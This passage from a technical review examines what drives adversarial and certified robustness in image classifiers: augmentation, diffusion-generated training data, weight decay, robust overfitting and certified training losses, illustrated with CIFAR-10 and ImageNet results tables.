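Without averaging, CutMix was no better than random crops. With averaging, it was 3 points better.

The proposed explanation is that averaging weights works like an ensemble of snapshots from one training run. An ensemble helps when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from a CutMix run had about the same robust accuracy, yet on the 10,000 test images each made around 888 errors that the other two did not. Networks trained with crops show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, so the average includes worse and worse snapshots. Averaging over more updates always helped with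 CutMix, while with crops the best τ was 0.9925, which covers only about 130 updates.

This explains the difference between crops and CutMix, but not the top row of the table. A network trained without augmentation should overfit at least as badly as one trained with crops, yet averaging added 7.5 points without augmentation and only 0.8 with crops.

The type of augmentation matters too. With averaging, MixUp beat crops by only 0.91 points, and it worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches 20 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust network relies on, whereas a pasted patch keeps its detail. The benefit of CutMix also depends on the dataset. It added only 0.5 points on SVHN's images of house numbers, probably because they often contain several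 digits.

### A regularizer that augmentation turned harmful

Augmentation can also determine whether another method seems to work. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) propose penalizing a network's sensitivity along directions where images quickly become less typical of the training data. A pretrained diffusion model estimates those directions. They trained a small residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with and without the penalty, under three levels of augmentation.

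| Augmentation | AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES | AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES + TASER | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | −1.3 points |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% | −6.9 points |
| Flips and crops | 34.4% | 25.7% | −12.2 points |

Flips and crops raised the baseline by 12.4 points, but they also changed the effect of the TASER penalty from a gain of 7.4 points to a loss of 8.7. Someone who tested TASER only without augmentation would therefore recommend it for adversarial training, even though it does worse than the baseline under the standard recipe, which includes flips and crops.

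Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the diffusion model gives poor directions for augmented images, though they note that their experiment can't isolate this cause. Flips alone removed most of the benefit under AutoAttack, and a mirrored frog is about as typical as the original, so poor directions may not fully explain the loss. Another possibility is that augmentation and the penalty together restrain the network too much, which would fit the large fall in clean accuracy.

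Even the best baseline in this experiment is weak. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and random crops, and it reached 50.52% at the same radius under a stronger set of attacks. The remaining differences between the two recipes, which include the optimizer, the number of epochs and weight averaging, apparently account for about 16 points, more than augmentation added.

### Making generated data

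A generative model can produce new images, whereas crops and patches only rearrange existing ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) set out the basic four-step method, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) refined it.

1. Train a generative model on the original training images. The usual choice is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture.
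2. Label the new images. Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked the generator for a particular class and used that class as the label.
3. Filter them, if desired. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the best 20% in each class. They skipped this step when they needed more than a million images.
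4. Train on a fixed mixture of real and generated images, attacking both kinds.

With α as the share of real images, the quantity to minimize is

α · (loss under attack on real images) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack on generated images)

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3 for a million generated images and 0.2 for larger sets. They still counted 50,000 images as one epoch, so an epoch took no longer than before. With α = 0.3, it contained 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the network trained on each real image about 120 times instead of 400, and on each of the million generated images about 14 times.

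The best mix of real and generated images depends on how good the generated ones are. As an extreme test, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry samples from these distributions. The samples helped most when 80% of each batch was real, and robust accuracy dropped when less than half of the batch was real.

### What the generated images added

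Gowal and colleagues compared this Gaussian with four proper generators by training the same 28-layer network on a million images from each. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
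| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Over ten runs without generated images, robust accuracy varied by about 0.39 points either way. The 0.93-point gain from blurry images is therefore modest evidence, especially since it was the best result from several mixtures. The 6.29-point gain from the diffusion model is far outside that range.

Better images mostly gave better robustness, but StyleGAN2 had a lower (better) FID than the diffusion model and helped less. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues looked for each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training, test and generated images. StyleGAN2's images were nearest to a training image slightly more often than to a test image (28.1% against 27.2%), which hints at memorization, while the diffusion model's images were nearest to each about equally often. StyleGAN2's imbalance seems too small to explain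 the 2.6-point gap in robust accuracy. The same test explains MixUp better, since 90% of its blended images were nearest to a training image and only 4% to a test image.

With 100 million generated images and a 70-layer network, Gowal and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%. Wang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% with 50 million images. In the closest comparison of the older and newer diffusion models, which used the same architecture, batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. Some of that rise may come from the new labelling and filtering rather than from better images. Still, Wang and colleagues' 28-layer network matched Gowal and colleagues' with one million images and 400 epochs instead of 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, which strongly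 supports the view that quality can replace quantity.

These results have since been surpassed. Brau and colleagues report a record of 74%, set by a network trained on 300 million generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 results for classifiers trained with zero to 50 million generated images. The last column shows the effect of adding the paper's own method, which trains the classifier's internal activations to resemble those of a diffusion model.

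| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-layer convolutional | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 28-layer convolutional | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 28-layer convolutional | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer | 20 million | 500 | 92.21% | 66.41% | 67.68% |
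| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

AutoAttack accuracy rises by 16 points from top to bottom, but every step changes something besides the images. The step from 1 million to 20 million images also used six times as many epochs, and the transformer trained four times as long on 50 million images as on 20 million. Comparing Wang and colleagues' 63.35% with Rebuffi and colleagues' 54.44% without generated images is fairer, because both used 28-layer networks, TRADES, weight averaging, the same batch size and 400 epochs. The difference is about 9 points, while five repeated runs of Wang and colleagues' network varied by only about 0.12 points.

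The gains now extend to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Huang and colleagues later used 4 million images from a newer generator and gained 4.9 points for one architecture and 3.3 for another.

### Smaller gains for certified accuracy

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four designs of Lipschitz network with Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images. The table compares each design's best certified accuracy, across all the settings tried, with and without these images.

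| Design | Norm and radius | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |

The gains are between 2 and 4.5 points, about half or less of what adversarial training gained from a million images. Differences in norm and radius can't explain the smaller gains, because the two ℓ∞ designs had the same perturbation limit as the adversarially trained networks and gained only 2 to 3 points.

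The size of the gain also depends heavily on other settings. SortNet normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Generated images added about 1.6 points with dropout and up to 5.3 without it. Most of this difference comes from the baseline, because removing dropout lowered SortNet's accuracy by 2.3 points with only real images but raised it by 0.5 points with generated ones. Longer training followed a similar pattern. Tripling the epochs for the largest LOT network left its certified accuracy at about 64.5% with only real images, but raised it from 67.5% to 69.1% with 5 million generated images.

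The number of generated images hardly mattered. For that same LOT network, 1, 5 and 10 million images gave 68.93%, 69.05% and 69.03%. A run of 600 epochs draws 21 million generated images, which is enough to use all 10 million. Brau and colleagues describe certified accuracy as rising steadily with the number of generated images, which doesn't fit these results. They also report gains of up to 8 points for Lipschitz networks, citing *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). That work used a better diffusion model than earlier Lipschitz work had, and a filter that discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of images. The filter's classifier was first trained on 940 million outside images, so the selection may have introduced a little outside knowledge.

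The gap between a network's training and test accuracy may explain why certified training gains less from generated images. Altstidl and colleagues found that this gap was a good predictor of how much generated images would help a network. Adversarially trained networks fit their training images so closely that the gap is wide, and extra images can do a lot to narrow it. Many Lipschitz networks fit their training images much less closely because of the limits on their layers. Prach and Lampert's networks did fit their training images after long training, so they should gain more from extra images.

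The certificate itself probably contributes, because it underestimates robustness when a network is more stable around an image than its Lipschitz bound guarantees. More data can widen the margins between classes, but it can't correct this underestimate.

### Transformed inputs, wrong labels and hard examples

The changes so far affect only the training images, but a trainer can also transform the whole dataset, including the test images. Ding and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, found that transformations that barely change clean accuracy can change robust accuracy considerably. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding of MNIST digits suggests how this could happen. Pushing every pixel value towards black or white leaves most photographs recognizable but makes a change of 8 levels less likely to move a pixel from the dark half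 of the range to the light half.

This is the least confounded evidence for the view, since the number of images and their labels stay the same. It is also a reason for caution when comparing datasets, because a radius of 8/255 can be a much more severe limit on one version of a dataset than on another.

Generated images, like Uesato and colleagues' unlabelled photographs, still help when many of their labels are wrong. Gowal and colleagues repeated their experiment with a much worse labeller, which was right on 74.47% of CIFAR-10 test images. The 28-layer network's robust accuracy fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, still well above the 54.44% it reached without generated images. The 70-layer network fell from 63.58% to 59.83%, losing more than half of its gain from generated images. But the real images in every batch kept their correct labels, so these results don't show how errors in the original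 dataset would affect robustness.

It is less clear which examples a trainer should prefer. Filters like Wang and colleagues' keep the images that a classifier finds easiest, on the theory that a low score indicates a bad picture or a wrong label. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, take the opposite approach in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small synthetic one. For each synthetic image they run an attack and measure the margin m that remains, meaning the correct class's lead over its closest rival. They then score the image as

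s = max(0, 1 − m)

and process the highest scores first, so that the images closest to failure, or already past it, get priority. Combined with a new loss that pushes classes apart, this beat earlier robust distillation methods by 2.8% on average under six attacks.

Li and colleagues overstate the case when they justify the ordering by arguing that the smallest margin governs robust error. Robust accuracy depends on how many margins are above zero, so improving the worst one from −5 to −4 changes nothing. It is more useful to improve margins just below zero, and some of the hardest images may have wrong labels. Distilled datasets are also tiny, so each image affects training far more than one among millions. Filtering may not matter much for generated data at full scale. Altstidl and colleagues drew their million images at random, to avoid bias from a filter, and still got nearly all the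 benefit of 10 million.

### New information or less overfitting?

Generated images might help because they teach the network something new, or because they stop it from memorizing the training set. Several results favour the second explanation. Gaussian samples helped a little even though they were blurry and unrealistic. SortNet no longer needed dropout when it was trained with generated images, which suggests that the images limit memorization as dropout does. Wang and colleagues report that their generated data eliminated robust overfitting.

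But preventing robust overfitting is not enough, and the added images evidently have to be realistic as well as new. CutMix also kept robust accuracy from falling late in training, yet the 28-layer network reached only 57.50% with it, compared with 63.35% with a million generated images. Gowal and colleagues also found that training on a million diffusion images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

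Gowal and colleagues offer a theory of when the realism of generated images matters. A network with unlimited capacity could become robust using a poor generator, provided that the generator sometimes produces every kind of realistic image and almost never produces adversarial examples for the labeller, and that the labeller is accurate on realistic images. A network with limited capacity wastes part of it on unrealistic images. They tested this by treating BigGAN's output as the real data and training on a mixture of 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images. When the 1% covered all ten classes, the 70-layer network was 17 points more robust than an 18-layer one.

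Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important factor. They cite the observation that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained with generated images needed 11 independent directions in its final features to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. This difference is small and is weak evidence about cause. Gowal and colleagues' comparison of generators is more direct evidence that quality matters, though quality may stop mattering once it is high enough.

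In Huang and colleagues' method, copying the diffusion model's internal activations added 2.4 points of robust accuracy when there were no generated images, but only 0.7 points with a million of them. The activations and the images therefore seem to provide some of the same information. When Huang and colleagues instead copied activations from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% from generated images alone. A network apparently learns something useful from generating images that it doesn't learn from classifying them.

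A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 can't add new facts about frogs or trucks, because all its information comes from the dataset's 50,000 training images and the assumptions built into the model's design. It can use those assumptions to generate plausible images between the real ones, which makes the existing information easier for a classifier to use.

A generator trained on more real images should then help more, and Wang and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, allow a rough test. The baseline, trained without generated images, had 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%. Adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet, which includes real photographs the classifier was not trained on, raised it to 31.30%. The second gain over the baseline was about five times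 as large as the first, although the two runs mixed real and generated images in different proportions and the ImageNet generator may have been trained on some of the test images.

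## The view that ordinary training settings decide adversarial robustness

With the same training images and method, robust accuracy can vary by several points depending on routine settings such as batch size, learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Papers often report these settings only in an appendix or in the released code. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, argued that such settings can change robust accuracy as much as many new methods do, while barely changing clean accuracy. If so, a new method may look better than an old one only because its developers chose better settings.

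Pang and colleagues collected the training settings used in 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. The papers also used three different values for weight decay, which sets the penalty on large weights.

Next, they took one recipe for plain adversarial training and changed one setting at a time. The recipe used PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. Training ran for 110 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. From each run, they kept the saved weights that did best against a 10-step PGD attack.

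### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the update is

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the loss + λ · θ)

Pang and colleagues tried the three published values of λ on a 34-layer network.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
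| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points, but AutoAttack accuracy varied by almost 6. Someone who tuned weight decay for clean accuracy would pick 0.0002 and lose about 3.5 points of robust accuracy. A network twice as wide showed the same pattern.

With weaker weight decay, the network learned faster, but its robust accuracy on test images began to fall earlier. To check whether this timing explained the whole difference, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate for the two lower weight decay values at epoch 40, just before the fall began, instead of at epoch 100. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network with stronger weight decay, but robust accuracy was still lower. Their plots suggest that stronger decay moves the decision boundary further from the images, although each plot covers only two directions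 around one image.

Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped two faster variants of adversarial training, but only by 1.1 and 1.4 points. Both used much shorter schedules, so they may have had less time to overfit.

### Batch size, batch normalization and other settings

Changing the batch size mattered mainly when the learning rate stayed the same. At a learning rate of 0.1, going from 128 to 512 images per batch lowered the 34-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. When Pang and colleagues also raised the learning rate fourfold, accuracy under PGD recovered to 55.49%.

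Batch normalization, which most of these networks use, standardizes the values in a layer by their mean and variance. During training it normally computes these statistics from the current batch, but it also keeps running averages for use at test time. Adversarial training can use either set of statistics when computing the attack. Across six architectures, using the running averages for the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. Unlike weight decay, this setting changed clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy.

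The table compares several other choices for a ResNet-18. The baseline had 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack.

| Change to the baseline | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages in batch normalization | +0.96 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | −0.01 | +0.76 | +0.73 |
| Learning rate rises gradually for 10 epochs | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
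| Adam optimizer instead of SGD | +0.68 | −4.71 | −4.47 |
| Training attack stops early | +4.00 | −0.93 | −1.91 |

Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct label, helped a little. The poor result for Adam may partly reflect its learning rate, since Pang and colleagues report only one value. In the bottom row, the attack used in training stops soon after it fools the network. This change raised clean accuracy by 4 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by less than 1 point, but the loss was twice as large under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD could easily make the loss of robustness look negligible.

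Most of these results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Pang and colleagues trained five networks with different seeds for one TRADES configuration, and AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Weight decay has a far larger effect. All their experiments used CIFAR-10, though, and they caution that the best settings may differ on other datasets.

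### Robust overfitting

Training length matters so much because of robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on the attacked training images.

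They found the same pattern on four datasets. The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, converted from error rates.

| Dataset | Radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Training against ℓ2 attacks led to smaller drops on SVHN (1.2 points) and CIFAR-10 (2.7 points).

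The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. The released TRADES code already did this by cutting the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopping one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy under attack fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. It reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES, so the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared.

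Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, which could have inflated the result. This seems to have mattered little. In another experiment, they chose the stopping point using 1,000 training images they had set aside, and a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% instead of 53.3%.

Pang and colleagues pointed out that early stopping isn't the whole explanation, because TRADES had used it too. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 while TRADES used 0.0002, and the two recipes also differed in batch normalization and in how they started the attack. Pang and colleagues found that these seemingly minor differences could change robust accuracy by about 5 points.

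### Possible causes and remedies

Robust accuracy begins to fall soon after the learning rate drops, but the suddenness of the drop does not seem to be the cause. When Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, the curves became smoother but the networks still overfitted. None of them matched the peak robust accuracy reached with a sudden drop.

An overly large network does not explain the decline in robust accuracy during training well either. In ordinary deep learning, test error can rise as networks grow and then fall as they grow further, which is called double descent. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern when they widened networks in adversarial training, and the widest networks did best. But at every width, robust accuracy ended well below its peak. Making a network larger and training it for longer both help it fit the training images, yet they had opposite effects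 on robust accuracy, and Rice and colleagues did not find out why.

They also tested standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, using the best strength they found for each.

| Remedy | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
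| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone, and they still had to be combined with it. Late in training with them, robust accuracy swung by several points from one epoch to the next, so the final weights could be much worse than the best ones. The large gain from the extra images supports the view that robust overfitting is partly due to a shortage of data.

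The right amount of training also depends on the amount of data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that 200 epochs gave the best robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone, while 400 were best with 500,000 extra images. Doubling these numbers lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 and 1.4 points respectively, despite early stopping. Comparing datasets with the same training schedule may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

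### Small gains that add up

The same paper measured how much ordinary choices could improve plain adversarial training. Ten runs of the baseline, a 28-layer network, averaged 50.80% robust accuracy, plus or minus 0.23 points. The table shows how each change, made alone and without extra data, affected that figure.

| Change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | −5.06 |
| Learning rate falls along a smooth cosine curve | −3.31 |
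| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | +0.51 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.80 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | +0.88 |
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | +1.11 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 |
| 34 layers and twice the width | +2.11 |

The researchers trained two networks for each change and kept the one that did better on validation images, which gives the changes a slight advantage over the ten-run average. Still, the table shows that the gain from TRADES is real but similar to the gain from averaging the weights, which adds almost no computation to training.

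Several of these changes work well together. A 70-layer network with TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and larger batches reached 57.20% under AutoAttack, up from a previous record of 53.74% without extra data. Nearly all of this improvement was possible without a larger network, since a 34-layer network, the same size as the previous best model, reached 56.86%. Its clean accuracy was also 0.5 points higher than that model's.

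Which of two settings works better can depend on other choices. The cosine schedule was 3.3 points worse than the stepwise schedule for the small network, but 0.24 points better for a 70-layer network with extra data and weight averaging.

A network's shape matters as well as its size. The same paper found that a 46-layer network scored about a point higher than a wider 28-layer one that took roughly the same time to train. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, with repeated runs on different seeds. They found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation.

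They also rearranged the layers within each block of a large network, keeping its parameter count and computation about the same. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack rose from 54.52% to 57.78%, while repeated runs varied by about 0.1 points. That gain is larger than the 1.11 points from TRADES in the table above. However, their baseline used a weight decay of 0.0002, so the gain might differ with the stronger weight decay that Pang and colleagues recommend.

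### How weight decay can change the best activation function

An activation function, such as ReLU, transforms each value before passing it to the next layer. Some studies found that replacing ReLU, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth function such as SiLU improves robustness.

The evidence on activation functions is inconsistent. Pang and colleagues found that softplus, a smooth activation function, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 from 48.96% to 50.35%, but raised that of a 34-layer network only from 53.80% to 53.88%. In *Uncovering the Limits*, SiLU helped both with and without extra data, but the ranking of the other functions changed when the researchers added data.

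Results from Huang and colleagues (2022) suggest that weight decay causes some of this inconsistency. Batch normalization standardizes each value, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Many training programs apply weight decay to the scale and shift along with all the other weights. Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions work well in adversarial training only if the scale and shift are exempt from weight decay.

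A small calculation shows a likely reason. SiLU is defined as

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

For inputs of 2 and −2, SiLU gives about 1.76 and −0.24, keeping most of the positive value and little of the negative one. If weight decay shrinks the learned scale tenfold, the inputs become 0.2 and −0.2, and SiLU gives about 0.11 and −0.09, roughly halving both. SiLU is nearly linear over this smaller range, and a network of nearly linear units can represent much less.

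ReLU doesn't have this problem. It turns 2 and −2 into 2 and 0, and 0.2 and −0.2 into 0.2 and 0, so the next layer can undo the reduction in scale completely by multiplying by ten. Weight decay on the learned scale can therefore make ReLU look better than SiLU even if SiLU would do better without the decay.

Pang and colleagues had a similar problem with four other activation functions. A weight decay of 0.0005 made those networks much worse, so the researchers used 0.00005 instead. Their comparison with ReLU therefore changes both the activation function and the weight decay, but keeping weight decay at 0.0005 would have been even less fair.

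### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* examines fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained network rather than the random weights used in the studies described so far. The study combined 40 pretrained networks with two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three training protocols, and tested every combination on six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations.

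One protocol updated all the weights for 50 epochs, another updated them all for 5 epochs, and the third trained only a new final layer for 50 epochs. The datasets had between about 1,000 and 7,000 training images. All training used ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 4/255. The tests covered unaltered images, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and ordinary damage such as blur and noise, so each combination of network, loss and protocol had 30 accuracy scores, five for each of the six datasets.

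The starting network mattered most. After 50 epochs of full training, each combination's average over its 30 scores ranged from 9% to 66%. The best combination used TRADES and started from a large convolutional network pretrained on labelled photographs. Training time also mattered, since no combination averaged more than 26% after 5 epochs.

The best kind of pretraining depended on the training protocol. With only 5 epochs of training, or with only the final layer trained, the top three combinations all started from networks that had already gone through adversarial training. With 50 epochs of full training, the best of these combinations ranked ninth. The advantage of TRADES also depended on network size and was greater for large networks.

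For each configuration, the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay and chose whether to use a cosine schedule. They kept the optimizer, batch size and augmentation fixed. Each search ran for up to 140 minutes on one processor and stopped unpromising trials early. Tuning each configuration separately is fairer than using the same settings everywhere, but large networks train more slowly and so got fewer trials.

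Each configuration has one score per test, with no measure of how scores vary across seeds. Averages over many networks are still informative, but the ranking of individual networks is less reliable. For example, three versions of one medium-sized convolutional network differed only in their pretraining. They averaged 55%, 52% and 50% with TRADES, and 30%, 47% and 44% with plain adversarial training. It seems unlikely that the change of loss alone lowered the first version's average by 25 points and the others' by only about 5 or 6. A failed search for settings or an unlucky run is a more plausible explanation.

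### Settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

A setting can also improve one kind of robustness while damaging another. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026) studied two kinds of attacker who can't see a network's weights. A transfer-based attacker uses other networks to prepare altered images, hoping that they also fool the target. A query-based attacker adjusts an image based on how the target responds.

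Zimmer and Karame trained models without adversarial training, varying the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time, with three runs for each value. The table shows how the learning rate affected a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks were limited to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the query-based attack was also limited to 500 queries.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer-based attack | Query-based attack |
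|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate increased robustness to the transfer-based attack but reduced robustness to the query-based attack, and the same happened on ImageNet.

The proposed explanation is that a high learning rate makes a network smoother, meaning its outputs change more gradually as the input changes. An attacker then has to make a larger change to fool it, which helps against query-based attacks. But smooth networks also tend to resemble one another, so an image that fools one is more likely to fool another. All the networks used to prepare the transfer-based attack were trained with default settings. A target trained with a very low learning rate may be safer partly because it is unusual, and that protection could shrink if attackers adapted.

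These scores aren't comparable with full AutoAttack scores, because AutoAttack can also use the network's gradients. Clean accuracy in the table also falls by 12 points at the low learning rate. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that balanced all three scores, and their best single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% against the transfer-based attack and 30% against the query-based one. Tuning the settings was much less effective than adversarial training, which reached 69% and 68% against the two attacks, with 86% clean accuracy.

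### What remains of the gains from better methods

Researchers who attribute robustness gains to better methods can reply that TRADES keeps an advantage when the training settings match. Pang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network with both methods at the same radius, and the table shows the AutoAttack accuracy for each.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | Advantage of TRADES |
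|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 points |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 points |

Changing the weight decay shifted the results of both TRADES and plain adversarial training by about 3 points, more than switching between the methods did. TRADES was better at both weight decay values. But when each method uses the settings from its own released code, TRADES gets 51.54% and plain adversarial training gets 52.19%. Mismatched settings can therefore hide a real improvement as well as create a false one.

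Part of TRADES's advantage may come from giving up some clean accuracy for robust accuracy. At a weight decay of 0.0005, its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than that of plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training can make a similar trade by using a larger radius in training than in testing. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that it reached 51.81% robust accuracy with a 20% larger radius, close to the 51.91% from TRADES at the normal radius. TRADES also improved, to 52.80%, with a 10% larger radius. At these larger radii, the two methods had similar clean accuracy, and TRADES was about a point more robust.

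MART, which gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, gained about as much as TRADES when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but did slightly worse than plain adversarial training when trained with extra images. One large network trained with MART had 71.08% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from the same year, trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. Neither Pang and colleagues nor *Uncovering the Limits* tested it, so their results can't show how much of the method's reported gain would remain under matched settings.

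## The view that better methods drive certified robustness

The evidence that new training methods help is stronger for certified robustness than for adversarial robustness, because the loss can determine whether a verifier proves anything at all. Gowal and colleagues' MNIST networks showed this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also shows it, with two CIFAR-10 networks of the same seven-layer design. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network trained with IBP bounds in its loss had 35.84% certified accuracy, while α,β-CROWN couldn't certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained network, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

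Neither more images nor a larger network can explain that difference. The difference shows that certified training is better than none, which few people dispute. The stronger claim is that certified accuracy has risen over the years because researchers kept finding better losses, layers and ways of using noise.

### Training on the worst case that a box allows

IBP training takes the smallest lead over each rival class that the box allows and computes the cross-entropy from those leads. With a single rival, the cross-entropy is

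log( 1 + e^(−lead) )

In the toy network from the start, the correct class leads by a − 3b after the ReLU. On the unaltered input, the lead is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40. The worst permitted change cuts the lead to 0.4, which raises the loss to 0.51. But the box allows a lead as low as −0.2, so IBP training uses a loss of 0.80.

In a deep untrained network the overestimate is far larger, and training on it from the first step is unstable. The original IBP method therefore raises the training radius from 0 to ε over a ramp-up period, which Kaulen and colleagues put at hundreds of epochs. During the ramp-up, the loss also shifts from clean to certified:

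(1 − κ) · (clean loss) + κ · (certified loss)

In the notation of *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), κ rises from 0 to either 0.5 or 1. Stopping at 0.5 leaves the clean loss half the weight, which favours clean accuracy over certified accuracy.

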